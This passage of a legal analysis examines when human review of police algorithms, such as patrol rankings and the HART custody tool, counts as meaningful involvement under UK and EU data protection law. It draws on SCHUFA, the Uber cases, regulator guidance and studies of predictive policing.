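The authority also suggests ways to test whether a review has any effect. Reviewers can make some decisions before they see the algorithm's output, so that the organisation can compare the two. The organisation can also add randomly chosen cases to those the algorithm selected. For example, a police force could add a few random squares to the algorithm's list. An inspector who approved the random squares as readily as the others would not be reviewing the list closely.

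A planted square is better evidence than the rate at which reviewers overrule the software. The final guidance includes this override rate among the things to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. But a low rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers may have sound reasons to agree with good software.

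The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), also advised on software that only selects people for closer examination. It concluded that public bodies could make such risk selections without specific legislation if they first examined and addressed the risk of discrimination. According to a government letter to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, the other main condition is that the selection may have consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention. The advice concerned Article 22 rather than policing, but the same reasoning would favour a force whose analysts properly investigated a software alert before any officer acted on it.

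### Scholarly accounts

Academics have asked questions that the regulators leave out, including who takes the blame, what outsiders can see, and why the law requires human involvement at all.

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) introduced the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include humans as little more than a rubber stamp. His cases include border searches based on airline passenger records and the moderation of social media posts, in which badly paid workers had only a few seconds to judge each item. Wagner concluded that it "would be hard to call them actual decision makers", a passage the Dutch authority quotes.

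Wagner agrees with the regulators that token review is not enough, but pays more attention to liability. A human with little control can still end up responsible for the result. The ICO's criteria do not cover what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system and turns out to be wrong. Suppose the inspector removes a square and a serious assault happens there that night. The inspector will have to explain the removal, but nobody is likely to ask why the software's other 19 squares were left alone. Approving the list is therefore safer for the inspector's career, regardless of their formal authority.

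Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, in *Strange Loops* (2019), distinguish actual human involvement from apparent involvement. A person may seem to be making a decision that software makes, or a process may seem automated when people do the work out of sight. They argue that a false appearance is itself harmful, because people can't make sensible choices about a system they misunderstand, and the public can't govern it properly.

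UK law, by contrast, makes the safeguards depend only on actual involvement, and the organisation itself is the first to assess that. If a force wrongly believes that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, it will not tell the people affected that the decision was automated, and they will have little reason to ask. Keeping records, as the ICO advises, helps investigators but does not make the software's role visible to the public.

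Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven disagree with the ICO more directly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a philosophical paper that grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, they set two conditions for control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

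That person could be a designer, though the ICO says a designer's work can never amount to meaningful involvement on its own. On the philosophers' account, a well-designed system may be under human control even when nobody reviews each output, and a diligent reviewer may not provide control if the system is designed for the wrong goal. For example, having an inspector check every square will not fix the problem if a force mainly wants to prevent violence but its software ranks squares by burglaries.

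The ICO has the better answer for decisions about individuals, because a designer can't consider the circumstances of someone who comes into custody two years later. In patrol planning, though, whoever chose the crime types, the size of the squares and the period of data probably shaped the ranking more than any inspector who edits it. A test that excludes those people leaves out much of the human influence on where patrols go.

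In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree with the ICO about designers. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision. They criticize lawmakers for often requiring a human without saying what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, making a decision more legitimate, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down.

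These roles call for different people and conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs good data and some grasp of statistics. Someone who protects a person's dignity needs to listen to that person, and someone who takes responsibility needs enough seniority to answer for the result. The ICO's five criteria mostly describe someone who corrects errors, and a reviewer could meet all five without hearing from the person affected. The Dutch authority gives more weight to dignity and mentions empathy and conscience among the things a human might contribute, but it admits that what makes intervention human is perhaps its hardest question.

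### The inspector's two mornings

The ICO's criteria can be applied to the inspector who approves the software's top 20 squares before a shift. Suppose that on Monday the inspector skims the list for a minute and approves it. On Tuesday the inspector spends 40 minutes checking the list against local intelligence, removes two squares and adds one.

**Review that affects the outcome.** The inspector acts in time on both days, before any officer sets out. But Monday's approval fails because a minute for 20 squares allows three seconds each, which is enough to read a location but not to ask why it ranks high. Tuesday's check passes because it allows two minutes a square, close to the two or three minutes that the analyst in the Kent trial needed to place one, and because the inspector takes a burglar's last target off the list after learning that officers have arrested him for a run of burglaries.

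The inspector's **ability to influence the outcome** depends on the software and the briefing, so it is the same on both days. The inspector has it if officers receive the edited list. But if the original squares go to officers' phones whatever the inspector does, even Tuesday's work has no effect.

**Discretion and authority.** The inspector has the same formal power on both days but doesn't use it on Monday. A force that relied on this power alone would be like the employer whose manager glanced at the red candidates. Under the Dutch authority's approach, it would also matter whether senior officers accepted changes to the list or demanded a justification for each one.

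Inspectors also need training and qualifications, which extra time does not provide. An inspector may know every street in the district without knowing that the software uses only recorded crime, or that a square can rank high and still have a low chance of crime on a given shift. Without that knowledge, even a careful check like Tuesday's could fail. This is easy to teach for a near-repeat model, which uses a short formula and three estimated values. It would be much harder to teach for software that combines hundreds of facts about a person.

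**Relevant data and factors.** On Monday the inspector considers only the ranking. On Tuesday the inspector uses local intelligence, which helps, but this criterion also requires considering what the ranking was based on. The inspector needs to see which crimes put each square on the list, and a printed map of 20 squares does not show that.

Monday's approval would almost certainly not count as meaningful involvement. Tuesday's probably would, if the inspector had suitable training and the software showed the crimes behind each square. If the inspector studied the top five squares on a third morning and approved the other 15 without reading them, that approval would fall between the two. By the ICO's reasoning about job candidates, those 15 squares would have had no meaningful review.

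The force's records could settle a dispute about whether the inspector really considered the list. A log of Tuesday's changes, with a reason for each, would be good evidence of real consideration. Monday's log would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the inspector opened the list at 6.00 and approved it at 6.01.

Local intelligence is often about people, as the Kent analyst's was. When the inspector uses it to choose squares, as in Tuesday's check, the patrol plan is based partly on personal data, even if the software's ranking was not. This more thorough review makes it harder to call the plan solely automated, but also harder to argue that data protection law does not apply to the plan at all.

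## Can a score be the decision when a human acts on it?

A score can be a decision in its own right if the person who acts on it relies on it heavily enough. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled this in December 2023 in SCHUFA, a case about credit scores. The ruling is the main legal argument against treating an officer's final say as decisive, because it places the decision at the point when the software produces the score, before the officer acts. The argument is stronger for scores about named suspects than for patrol plans.

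### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as those others have. It does not lend money. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

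The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether a score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision may include "a measure". SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

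The court then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA's calculation would be mere preparation, so OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain it. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

The court did not ask what the bank's staff did with the score, how long they spent on it, or whether they understood it. Once the score was the decision, the staff were acting after it had been made, and their behaviour mattered only as evidence of how much the score affected people. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on human oversight, explains that a score can therefore be decisive even if the person responsible has real power to depart from it. A loan officer could have all the authority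 and training that the ICO asks for, and the score would still be the decision if a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, question its factual premise that lenders rely strongly on the score. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, they write that, in their experience, credit agencies usually tell lenders by contract to consider other factors. A contract is poor evidence of what lenders do, but a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals either, because people with low scores often have debts or low incomes that a lender would notice anyway.

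In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another weighs it against other evidence. This creates a practical problem for credit agencies, which have to tell people about automated decisions before processing their data but may not yet know how their customers will use the score. A police force that scores suspects for its own officers has less excuse for not knowing, since it can check how they use the scores.

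### What Dun and Bradstreet added

The court in SCHUFA held that scoring could fall under Article 22, which brings a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it did not weigh that right against the company's trade secrets. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, therefore overstates the judgment when he writes that the court rejected SCHUFA's claim to trade secrecy.

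It did so in February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet*, a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of another company's automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the credit company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Mike notes that the explanation has to help people contest the result. A company can't refuse simply by pleading trade secrecy, because a court or regulator must weigh its interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

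*Dun and Bradstreet* therefore increases the burden on those who take automated decisions, without changing what counts as one. Its direct effect on policing is small because it interprets a right of access in the GDPR. Lynskey points out that the Law Enforcement Directive doesn't expressly require police to tell people that an automated decision exists, let alone explain its logic.

### Decisions taken in stages

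Reuben Binns and Michael Veale described the problem behind SCHUFA two years earlier, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). Article 22 refers to "a decision", but organisations often reach an outcome in several steps, only some of which involve a human. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt reviewed their article for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, and set out the difficulties they found.

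Human involvement in a process may not reach everyone in it. Suppose a force's software scores 1,000 suspects a year and passes the 200 with moderate scores to officers, who interview each of them about a rehabilitation place. The force can truthfully say that its officers take great care over who gets a place. But the other 800 never reach an officer, so the software's sorting is final for them.

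It is also unclear whether the decision in this example is the software's sorting, the officer's choice after the interview, or both. The GDPR does not make clear whether a system must actually harm someone or only be capable of it. For example, a suspect whom the software excludes might have turned down a place anyway.

Earlier automation may still affect people whose cases reach a human, because it determines what the human sees. An officer who opens a file marked "high risk" starts with a different impression than one who opens the same file unmarked. In her Jotwell review, Hildebrandt calls this perhaps the most significant of the difficulties, because the law applies to the last step without accounting for how earlier steps shaped the choice.

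SCHUFA partly answers this by treating an early stage as the decision when it nearly settles the outcome. It is less helpful when the early stage only narrows the options or changes who gets closer attention. The British government relied on that distinction when campaigners challenged its visa streaming tool, arguing that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When is a decision automated?*. The government agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on the argument. A police force could make much the same argument about software that allocates patrols.

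An early stage can also have a significant effect by itself. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). CNIL reports that the regulator counted temporary suspensions for suspected fraud as automated decisions. Uber replied that these were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. But a suspended driver can't earn in the meantime, and a review before permanent deactivation doesn't prevent that loss. If the regulator's view still stands after Uber's appeal, it will weaken any defence that a human eventually reviews the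 case.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

SCHUFA and its customers were separate organisations, but when software and staff belong to the same one, a court can examine what the staff did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so in April 2023, in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated each case using internal protocols and its own experience, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this in 2021 as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

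The appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in Fountain Court Chambers' translation. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

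The same team and the same kind of software produced both automated and human decisions. The district court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference in each driver's case. To meet the appeal court's standard, a police force would need something like notes of what the officers checking a score asked and why they agreed with the software. A policy document stating that two officers check every score would not be enough.

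The distinction also determined who could demand an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. He argues that software can be crucial to a decision a human makes, and that the person affected has just as much interest in knowing how it worked. Austria's regulator had taken the view in 2020 that the right is not limited to solely automated decisions.

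Even the successful drivers had trouble getting an explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two of them and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. ADCU says Uber had only supplied more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed.

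Regulators have looked for similar evidence elsewhere. Mike describes a Portuguese university that planned to use software to estimate the likelihood that students were cheating in online exams. Professors would decide whether to investigate, but the university had given them no guidance on interpreting the scores. The Portuguese regulator concluded in 2021 that they might routinely confirm the software's results. The Spanish regulator, by contrast, found that staff at the bank Caixabank used independent judgement when they set credit terms from customer profiles, so Article 22 did not apply. It still fined the bank €6 million, partly for not telling customers enough about the profiles.

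### A ruling on passenger data

The CJEU's most relevant ruling for policing, *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), came before SCHUFA. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the collection of airline passengers' booking data. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these data to a national unit, which automatically compares them with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive requires a human to review every match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority for action.

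The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. National units must give their reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to a possible offender and whether the system discriminates. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention, partly because a reviewer might not be able to tell why such a system had flagged someone.

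In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the automated match for at least five of every six people flagged, so the need for review was obvious. In SCHUFA, by contrast, banks refused almost everyone with a low score. A police force can use the passenger data case to argue that human review works if its officers regularly reject the software's suggestions and record their reasons. It would be much harder to rely on that case if the officers approved nearly everything.

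### From lenders to the police

SCHUFA interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police, uses the same key phrase. A police force in an EU member state would therefore have a weak argument if it dismissed SCHUFA as a case about the GDPR. Lynskey notes that the EU's data protection authorities considered their guidelines on Article 22 relevant to Article 11, though with "important caveats and specifications".

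A better argument for distinguishing SCHUFA is that a police force usually both scores people and acts on the scores. It can't send a suspect to another organisation for an explanation, so the gap in protection that worried the court need not arise. Boardman and Lölfing think there may be room to distinguish such situations. But the CJEU had already concluded from the wording of Article 22 and the score's effect that the score was a decision, and used the gap to support that conclusion. A later court could apply the same reasoning to an organisation that does both, or limit the ruling to cases with a separate scorer.

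A Dutch court faced a similar question in a case about SyRI, a government system that combined public bodies' data to find possible welfare fraud. Campaigners argued that a risk report on someone was itself a decision under Article 22. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a report significantly affected the person but declined to say whether it was an automated decision. The court instead considered the effect under the right to private life. A state's risk score can therefore be legally important even if it isn't a decision.

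British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* argues that a UK court would and should take a similar approach. It predates the 2025 Act, which made that argument harder to make. Under the Act's definition, heavy reliance on a score is only a reason to doubt that a human was meaningfully involved, whereas in SCHUFA it was enough to make the score itself the decision.

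The Act still leaves room for SCHUFA's reasoning because it doesn't specify which step in a process is the decision. A suspect's lawyer could argue that the score was itself a decision and that no human was involved in calculating it. A court might well reply that this would deprive the new definition of much of its meaning, because an officer could consider every case properly and still not count as involved in the decision if they usually agreed with the score.

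### Durham's HART tool

HART is a good test of these arguments because a suspect needed a moderate-risk score to qualify for the rehabilitation programme. Statistical researchers at the University of Cambridge developed HART with Durham Constabulary. According to Lynskey, they built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 predictors, of which 29 concerned the suspect's offending history. The other five were age, gender, two forms of residential postcode, and the number of police intelligence reports about the suspect.

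The developers preferred errors that overestimated risk to errors that underestimated it. The model's overall accuracy was 68.5% when they built it and 62.8% in a later assessment. The most dangerous error, classing a high-risk offender as low risk, was no more common in the later assessment, but the model overestimated risk more often. The developers acknowledged that if officers treated the forecast as decisive, an unacceptable number of people could be wrongly classed as high risk.

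Durham argued that HART only advised custody officers, who made the decision themselves. Lynskey, writing before the SCHUFA judgment, thought that a force could describe HART's recommendation as "an interim decision, at most" and say that the officer's choice was what affected the suspect. SCHUFA made a similar argument about its own role and lost. If custody officers turned away almost everyone whom HART classed as high risk, its forecast largely determined the outcome for those suspects, as SCHUFA's score did for borrowers.

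HART's official status as advice is therefore weak evidence that officers made the decisions themselves. Durham's custody records would be better evidence, because they could show how many suspects with a high score got a place anyway. The tool was wrong about 37 times in 100, so officers who considered each case properly would probably have disagreed with it fairly often. Near-total agreement would suggest they were deferring to it.

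But agreement alone can mislead about the score's influence, as it could with the banks. Suppose officers who see the score refuse a place to 97 of 100 high-risk suspects. If officers who don't see it refuse 60 of 100 similar suspects, the score accounts for about 37 refusals and has a strong influence. If they refuse 95, it accounts for only about two, and officers mostly reach the same answer without it. A force could run this comparison fairly cheaply by hiding the score in a random sample of cases.

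The campaign group Big Brother Watch said HART's postcode data came from Experian, a data broker whose postcode profiles had labels such as "Asian Heritage". Lynskey suggested that such a profile might itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. This case is closer to SCHUFA, because a private company produces the profile and a separate organisation uses it. But HART combined the postcode data with 32 other predictors, so it would be hard to show that the force drew strongly on Experian's profile.

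### Drawing strongly on a patrol ranking

A patrol ranking could easily have as much influence over patrols as SCHUFA's scores had over loans. Suppose the inspector receives 20 squares for each of two shifts a day and removes 12 in a 30-day month. Officers then patrol 1,188 of the 1,200 listed squares, or 99%. The inspector draws strongly on the ranking, in any ordinary sense of those words.

The inspector also sees only the highest-ranked squares. In Maidstone the software's 20 squares covered 0.11% of the district, which implies about 18,000 squares in all. Unless the inspector adds squares from local knowledge, the software alone determines that the rest get no extra patrols. Binns and Veale describe this situation, in which human review covers only what an automated stage lets through. But the effects on residents are harder to judge than those of a refused loan, since an omitted square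 may mean less protection for some people and fewer police stops for others.

The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker for searches than for patrols. In that case, OQ's low score was likely to lead to a refusal for OQ. A square's high rank leads to a patrol, but the patrol may never lead to a search. If 5,000 people pass through the listed squares during patrols that month and officers search ten of them, only 0.2% are searched. That is far below "almost all cases", even though the inspector followed the ranking almost completely.

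The best reply for the police is to accept that the software largely determines where officers go but deny that it determines whom they search, because an officer makes that choice on the street from what the person does or says. This argument doesn't depend on the inspector. It would be weaker if officers treated someone's presence in a forecast square as a reason to search them, because the ranking would then influence the search. Someone who objects to the patrol rather than a search faces a different obstacle, because sending officers to an area may not be a decision about any particular person.

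## Is sending a patrol to an area a decision about a person?

Sending a patrol to an area is usually not a decision about a person, because a patrol plan sets where officers go without singling out anyone they might meet there. The safeguards for automated decisions apply only if there is personal data, a decision about a particular person and a significant adverse effect. Human involvement matters only once those conditions are met. A plan built from crime locations probably rests on some personal data, but it is hard to describe as a decision about anyone. It is easier to describe that way when the software also uses information about where known offenders live.

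### Four rulings on personal data

The CJEU has usually read the definition of personal data broadly, but its rulings leave room for argument about when information "relates to" someone.

In *YS* (2014), three people who had applied to live in the Netherlands asked to see the internal notes on their cases. Each note contained facts about the applicant, such as name and nationality, and an official's legal analysis. The court held that the facts were personal data but the analysis was not. People have a right to see their data so that they can check and correct them, and the court thought that an applicant could not do this with a legal analysis. Lynskey considers this reasoning misguided because the court should have decided whether the analysis was personal data before asking which rights followed. Instead, it let its doubts about the right of access settle whether the analysis was personal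 data.

The court seemed to correct this in *Nowak* (2017), the case about exam answers. It looked for a link between the information and a particular person, and said that whether information is personal data could not depend on the rights that would follow. But it did not overrule *YS*, and it pointed out that a candidate could have the answers checked for accuracy. A later court could therefore still hold that information nobody can check or correct is not personal data.

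*Breyer* (2016) concerned whether website visitors could be identified from their internet addresses. The court held that a visitor was identifiable because the website's operator had legal means of finding the visitor's name, even though it needed help from the authorities and the internet provider. Those means would not have been enough if using them had taken disproportionate effort.

The court returned to both questions in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. It also held that coded data can be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each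 can identify the people concerned. The Board could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

### Inputs, model and output

Lynskey, writing before *EDPS v SRB*, divides a PredPol forecast into three stages: the input crime data, the algorithm's processing of them, and the resulting recommendation. She thinks all three probably involve personal data. The case is much stronger for the inputs than for the other two stages.

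In the force's hands, the inputs are probably personal data, even if the software reads only the type, place and time of each crime. The fact that someone broke into a particular house on a particular night relates to the people who live there. The force's own record of a burglary normally names the victim, so the police already know whose home it was without the camera footage or phone records that she has in mind.

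Under *EDPS v SRB*, the software company could be in a different position from the force because it receives no names. It could probably still identify the burgled household from a full address, but this would be much harder if the force converted each address to a map square before sending it.

The model's general settings, which are the average number of follow-on crimes (θ) and the speed at which the effect fades (ω), come from a year of crimes across the whole district. No householder could check or correct them, so even on the court's reasoning in *YS* they would not be personal data.

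The output is the difficult stage because the estimated rate for a quiet square can reveal a single event. In the earlier invented example, a burglary raised a square's daily rate from 0.01 to 0.028, and anyone who knew the formula could infer from the rise that one crime had happened there the day before. That identifies the household if the square contains only one farmhouse, though not if it contains a hundred flats. However, officers usually see only a map of the top squares, without the rates.

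Lynskey argues that the output relates to people in the area through its purpose, which is to influence how police treat them, or through its effect on them. Identification is no great obstacle, since a police force can easily find out who lives in a square. The argument is weaker on the link to any one person, because the court in *Nowak* looked for a link to a particular person and a ranking has much the same consequences for everyone in the square.

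A patrol can also achieve its purpose without the police identifying anyone. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) cites hotspot research suggesting that visible officers deter crime even without direct contact with potential offenders. If data became personal whenever its use influenced people, almost any data could qualify. Lynskey quotes the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, who asked whether even the weather data from a smart-city project would count.

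The ranking is therefore probably not the personal data of everyone in the listed squares. But a patrol plan can still meet the first condition. That condition requires only that the decision be based partly on personal data, and the burglary records used to produce the ranking probably qualify. Those records concern the victims of past burglaries, however, and contain nothing about the man an officer later searches in the street.

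### A plan that names no one

In its draft guidance on the general rules, the ICO interprets "decision" broadly to include any conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A ranked list of squares influences where officers go, so it could be a decision in that sense.

The ICO applies the rules on automated decision-making only when a system makes a decision "about a person", and it expects the system to evaluate personal information. Its example is a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether they can rent an expensive property. Near-repeat software makes no comparable judgement about anyone. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive has the same focus, since its heading refers to automated *individual* decision-making.

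A patrol plan contains instructions only for officers, so if it is a decision about anyone, it is about the officers whose shift it organises. Residents could object that a decision about a place is a decision about the people in it, since a curfew on a housing estate concerns everyone who lives there even though it names no one. But a curfew differs from a patrol plan because it requires each resident to stay indoors.

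The residents' argument gets stronger as the area gets smaller. A square of 150 by 150 metres could hold hundreds of people in a town but only a single farm in the countryside. If a police force sends a car to that farm every night, the plan is hard to distinguish from a decision about the farmer. Neither the directive nor the UK Act specifies how small a group must be before a decision about the group becomes a decision about its members.

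In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the CJEU rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, and suggested that countries could instead keep records from particular areas. The judgment gives the police some support, because the court saw targeting an area as less intrusive than keeping records on everyone. Lynskey calls the court's approach to geographic targeting uncritical.

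The comparison with patrols is limited, though, because keeping phone records from an area creates data about every phone user there, while a patrol car creates no record of the people it passes. Live facial recognition, which the government is funding in knife crime hotspots, does process the faces of passers-by. But the cameras are a separate use of personal data, and their effects on passers-by don't make the earlier choice of hotspot a decision about each person.

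### Increased surveillance as an adverse effect

The best authority residents can cite is the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive* (2017), which gives "increased security measures or surveillance" by the authorities as a typical adverse effect of automated decisions. A patrol is surveillance in the ordinary sense of the word, and a highly ranked area gets more of it.

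The example is less helpful in context, because the Working Party was explaining what an adverse *legal* effect might be, and a patrol does not change anyone's legal position. Officers have the same ordinary powers in a listed square as on any other street. The Working Party's example of a significant but non-legal effect was a passenger who can't board because of a blacklist entry. Extra surveillance of a named suspect resembles that case more closely than a patrol car on a public road does. The Working Party also excluded trivial effects and said that an effect must be substantial enough to deserve attention and influence the individual.

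A patrol's effect on some people could meet that standard. A teenager whom officers have often searched may avoid his own street because of a patrol that reassures a shopkeeper. The ICO recognises that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for those at risk, such as children. It advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't tell whom a decision will significantly affect. A police force could hardly follow that advice for patrols, because it would have to let everyone who passes through a square contest a list that changes every shift.

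One 15-minute visit is trivial for most people, but a busy square may appear on the list repeatedly because its background rate reflects a full year of crime. If officers visit a street on 200 days in a year, residents may feel an effect that no single day's list produced. They would have to argue that the force had in substance made one continuing decision to patrol their street. That argument is more plausible if the force uses a fixed hotspot map than if software recalculates the list every day.

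Lynskey also asks whether harm to a whole area, such as stigma, would be enough, or whether someone would have to show adverse effects particular to them. She leaves the question open. The legal wording favours requiring effects on the individual, since Article 11 refers to a decision that significantly affects "him or her" and the UK definition also refers to the effect on the data subject.

Harm can be individual even when many people share it. If officers repeatedly question 30 residents because of a forecast, each resident has been affected and doesn't need to show that the others were not. Stigma is harder to prove. A forecast map that only officers see can't damage an estate's reputation directly, so a resident would need evidence that the map changed how officers behaved there.

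The Working Party had no doubt that discrimination significantly affects people, so it matters whether officers treat people differently in forecast squares and whether this affects some ethnic groups more than others.

### What happens to people in forecast squares

Researchers have measured arrests in forecast squares more carefully than stops and searches. The best evidence comes from two American studies of PredPol's method, which reach different conclusions about race.

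Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, returned to the Los Angeles trial in which officers received either the software's map or an analyst's. In all three divisions, officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's squares as in the analyst's. Total arrests did not rise in any division. The authors' explanation for the doubling is that more crime occurred in the software's squares, and they compared arrests as a share of crimes:

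| Division | Analyst's squares | Software's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant. The adjustment is a reasonable way to test whether officers made more arrests than the level of crime would predict, but it doesn't remove the doubling, which is what people in those squares would have noticed.

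The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the analyst's maps and the software's. This comparison is limited because both maps sent officers to places with a lot of crime. If the analyst's patrols already led to biased arrests, and the software's led to equally biased ones, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

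They also had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest. By their figures, the Los Angeles police make about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which 1.6% are arrests, so the study captured only a small fraction of them. They think it unlikely that stops increased while arrests did not. That is fair for the divisions as a whole, but arrests did increase inside the software's squares, and stops may well have increased there too.

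The economist Ranae Jabri's working paper *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) compares squares on PredPol's list with similar squares that were not on it, in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the squares on the list. The software kept calculating the list from the original crimes in the background, so Jabri could see which squares officers would have received without the change. She used these as a comparison group for the squares that officers had received before the change.

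Serious property and violent crime fell by about three crimes for every 1,000 listed squares, and Jabri found no sign that it had moved to the surrounding squares. But racial disparities in arrests widened. For serious violent crime, the gap grew because officers arrested fewer white people, not because they arrested more Black people. For traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, there was evidence that they arrested more Black people, though Jabri describes it as only suggestive. The traffic result is more worrying for this condition because it points to an added burden on people in listed squares.

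There is less evidence from Britain. The Metropolitan Police answered freedom of information requests about its risk terrain modelling in 2023 and 2024. Both times it said local teams might use the maps to plan patrols and might also identify places for stop and search within the risky areas. It had no comprehensive review of the tool. In the later reply it said it was considering a randomised trial, if it could find the money and staff. It has therefore confirmed that a forecast can influence where searches happen, but not how many more people officers search as a result.

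Amnesty's 2025 report argues that forecasts lead to more stops and searches in the areas they pick out, drawing partly on interviews about life under heavy policing. Interviews are good evidence of how repeated stops feel and how people change their behaviour to avoid them, but weak evidence that the software caused the stops. People who are stopped don't know whether they were in a forecast square, and officers patrolled many of the same streets before the force had any software.

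### The officer's decision to search

Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), an officer in England or Wales generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will find something such as stolen goods or a weapon before searching someone. An officer who forms that suspicion from what the person is doing is meaningfully involved in the decision to search, regardless of why the officer was in the area.

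The forecast may still influence what the officer suspects, as the American law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argued in 2012. American courts look at all the circumstances of a stop and can take into account that it happened in a high-crime area. Ferguson expected forecasts to become one of those circumstances. For example, on most streets an officer might drive past a man with a large rucksack who is looking at houses, but the same behaviour may look like preparation for a crime in a square that the software has listed for burglary.

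Forecasts could also influence officers who never mention them as a reason for a stop. Brantingham and colleagues report the concern that officers who know they are in a forecast area may become more alert in ways that amplify existing bias. They might then stop a Black or Latino man whom they would have ignored elsewhere.

A forecast can be very useful for choosing which streets to patrol, but it is a poor reason to suspect or search any particular person. Even in Maidstone, where the largest share of crime fell within the software's squares, there was only about one crime for every 40 squares. If 100 people pass through a square during a shift and one offender commits each crime, the chance that a given passer-by is the offender is about 1 in 4,000.

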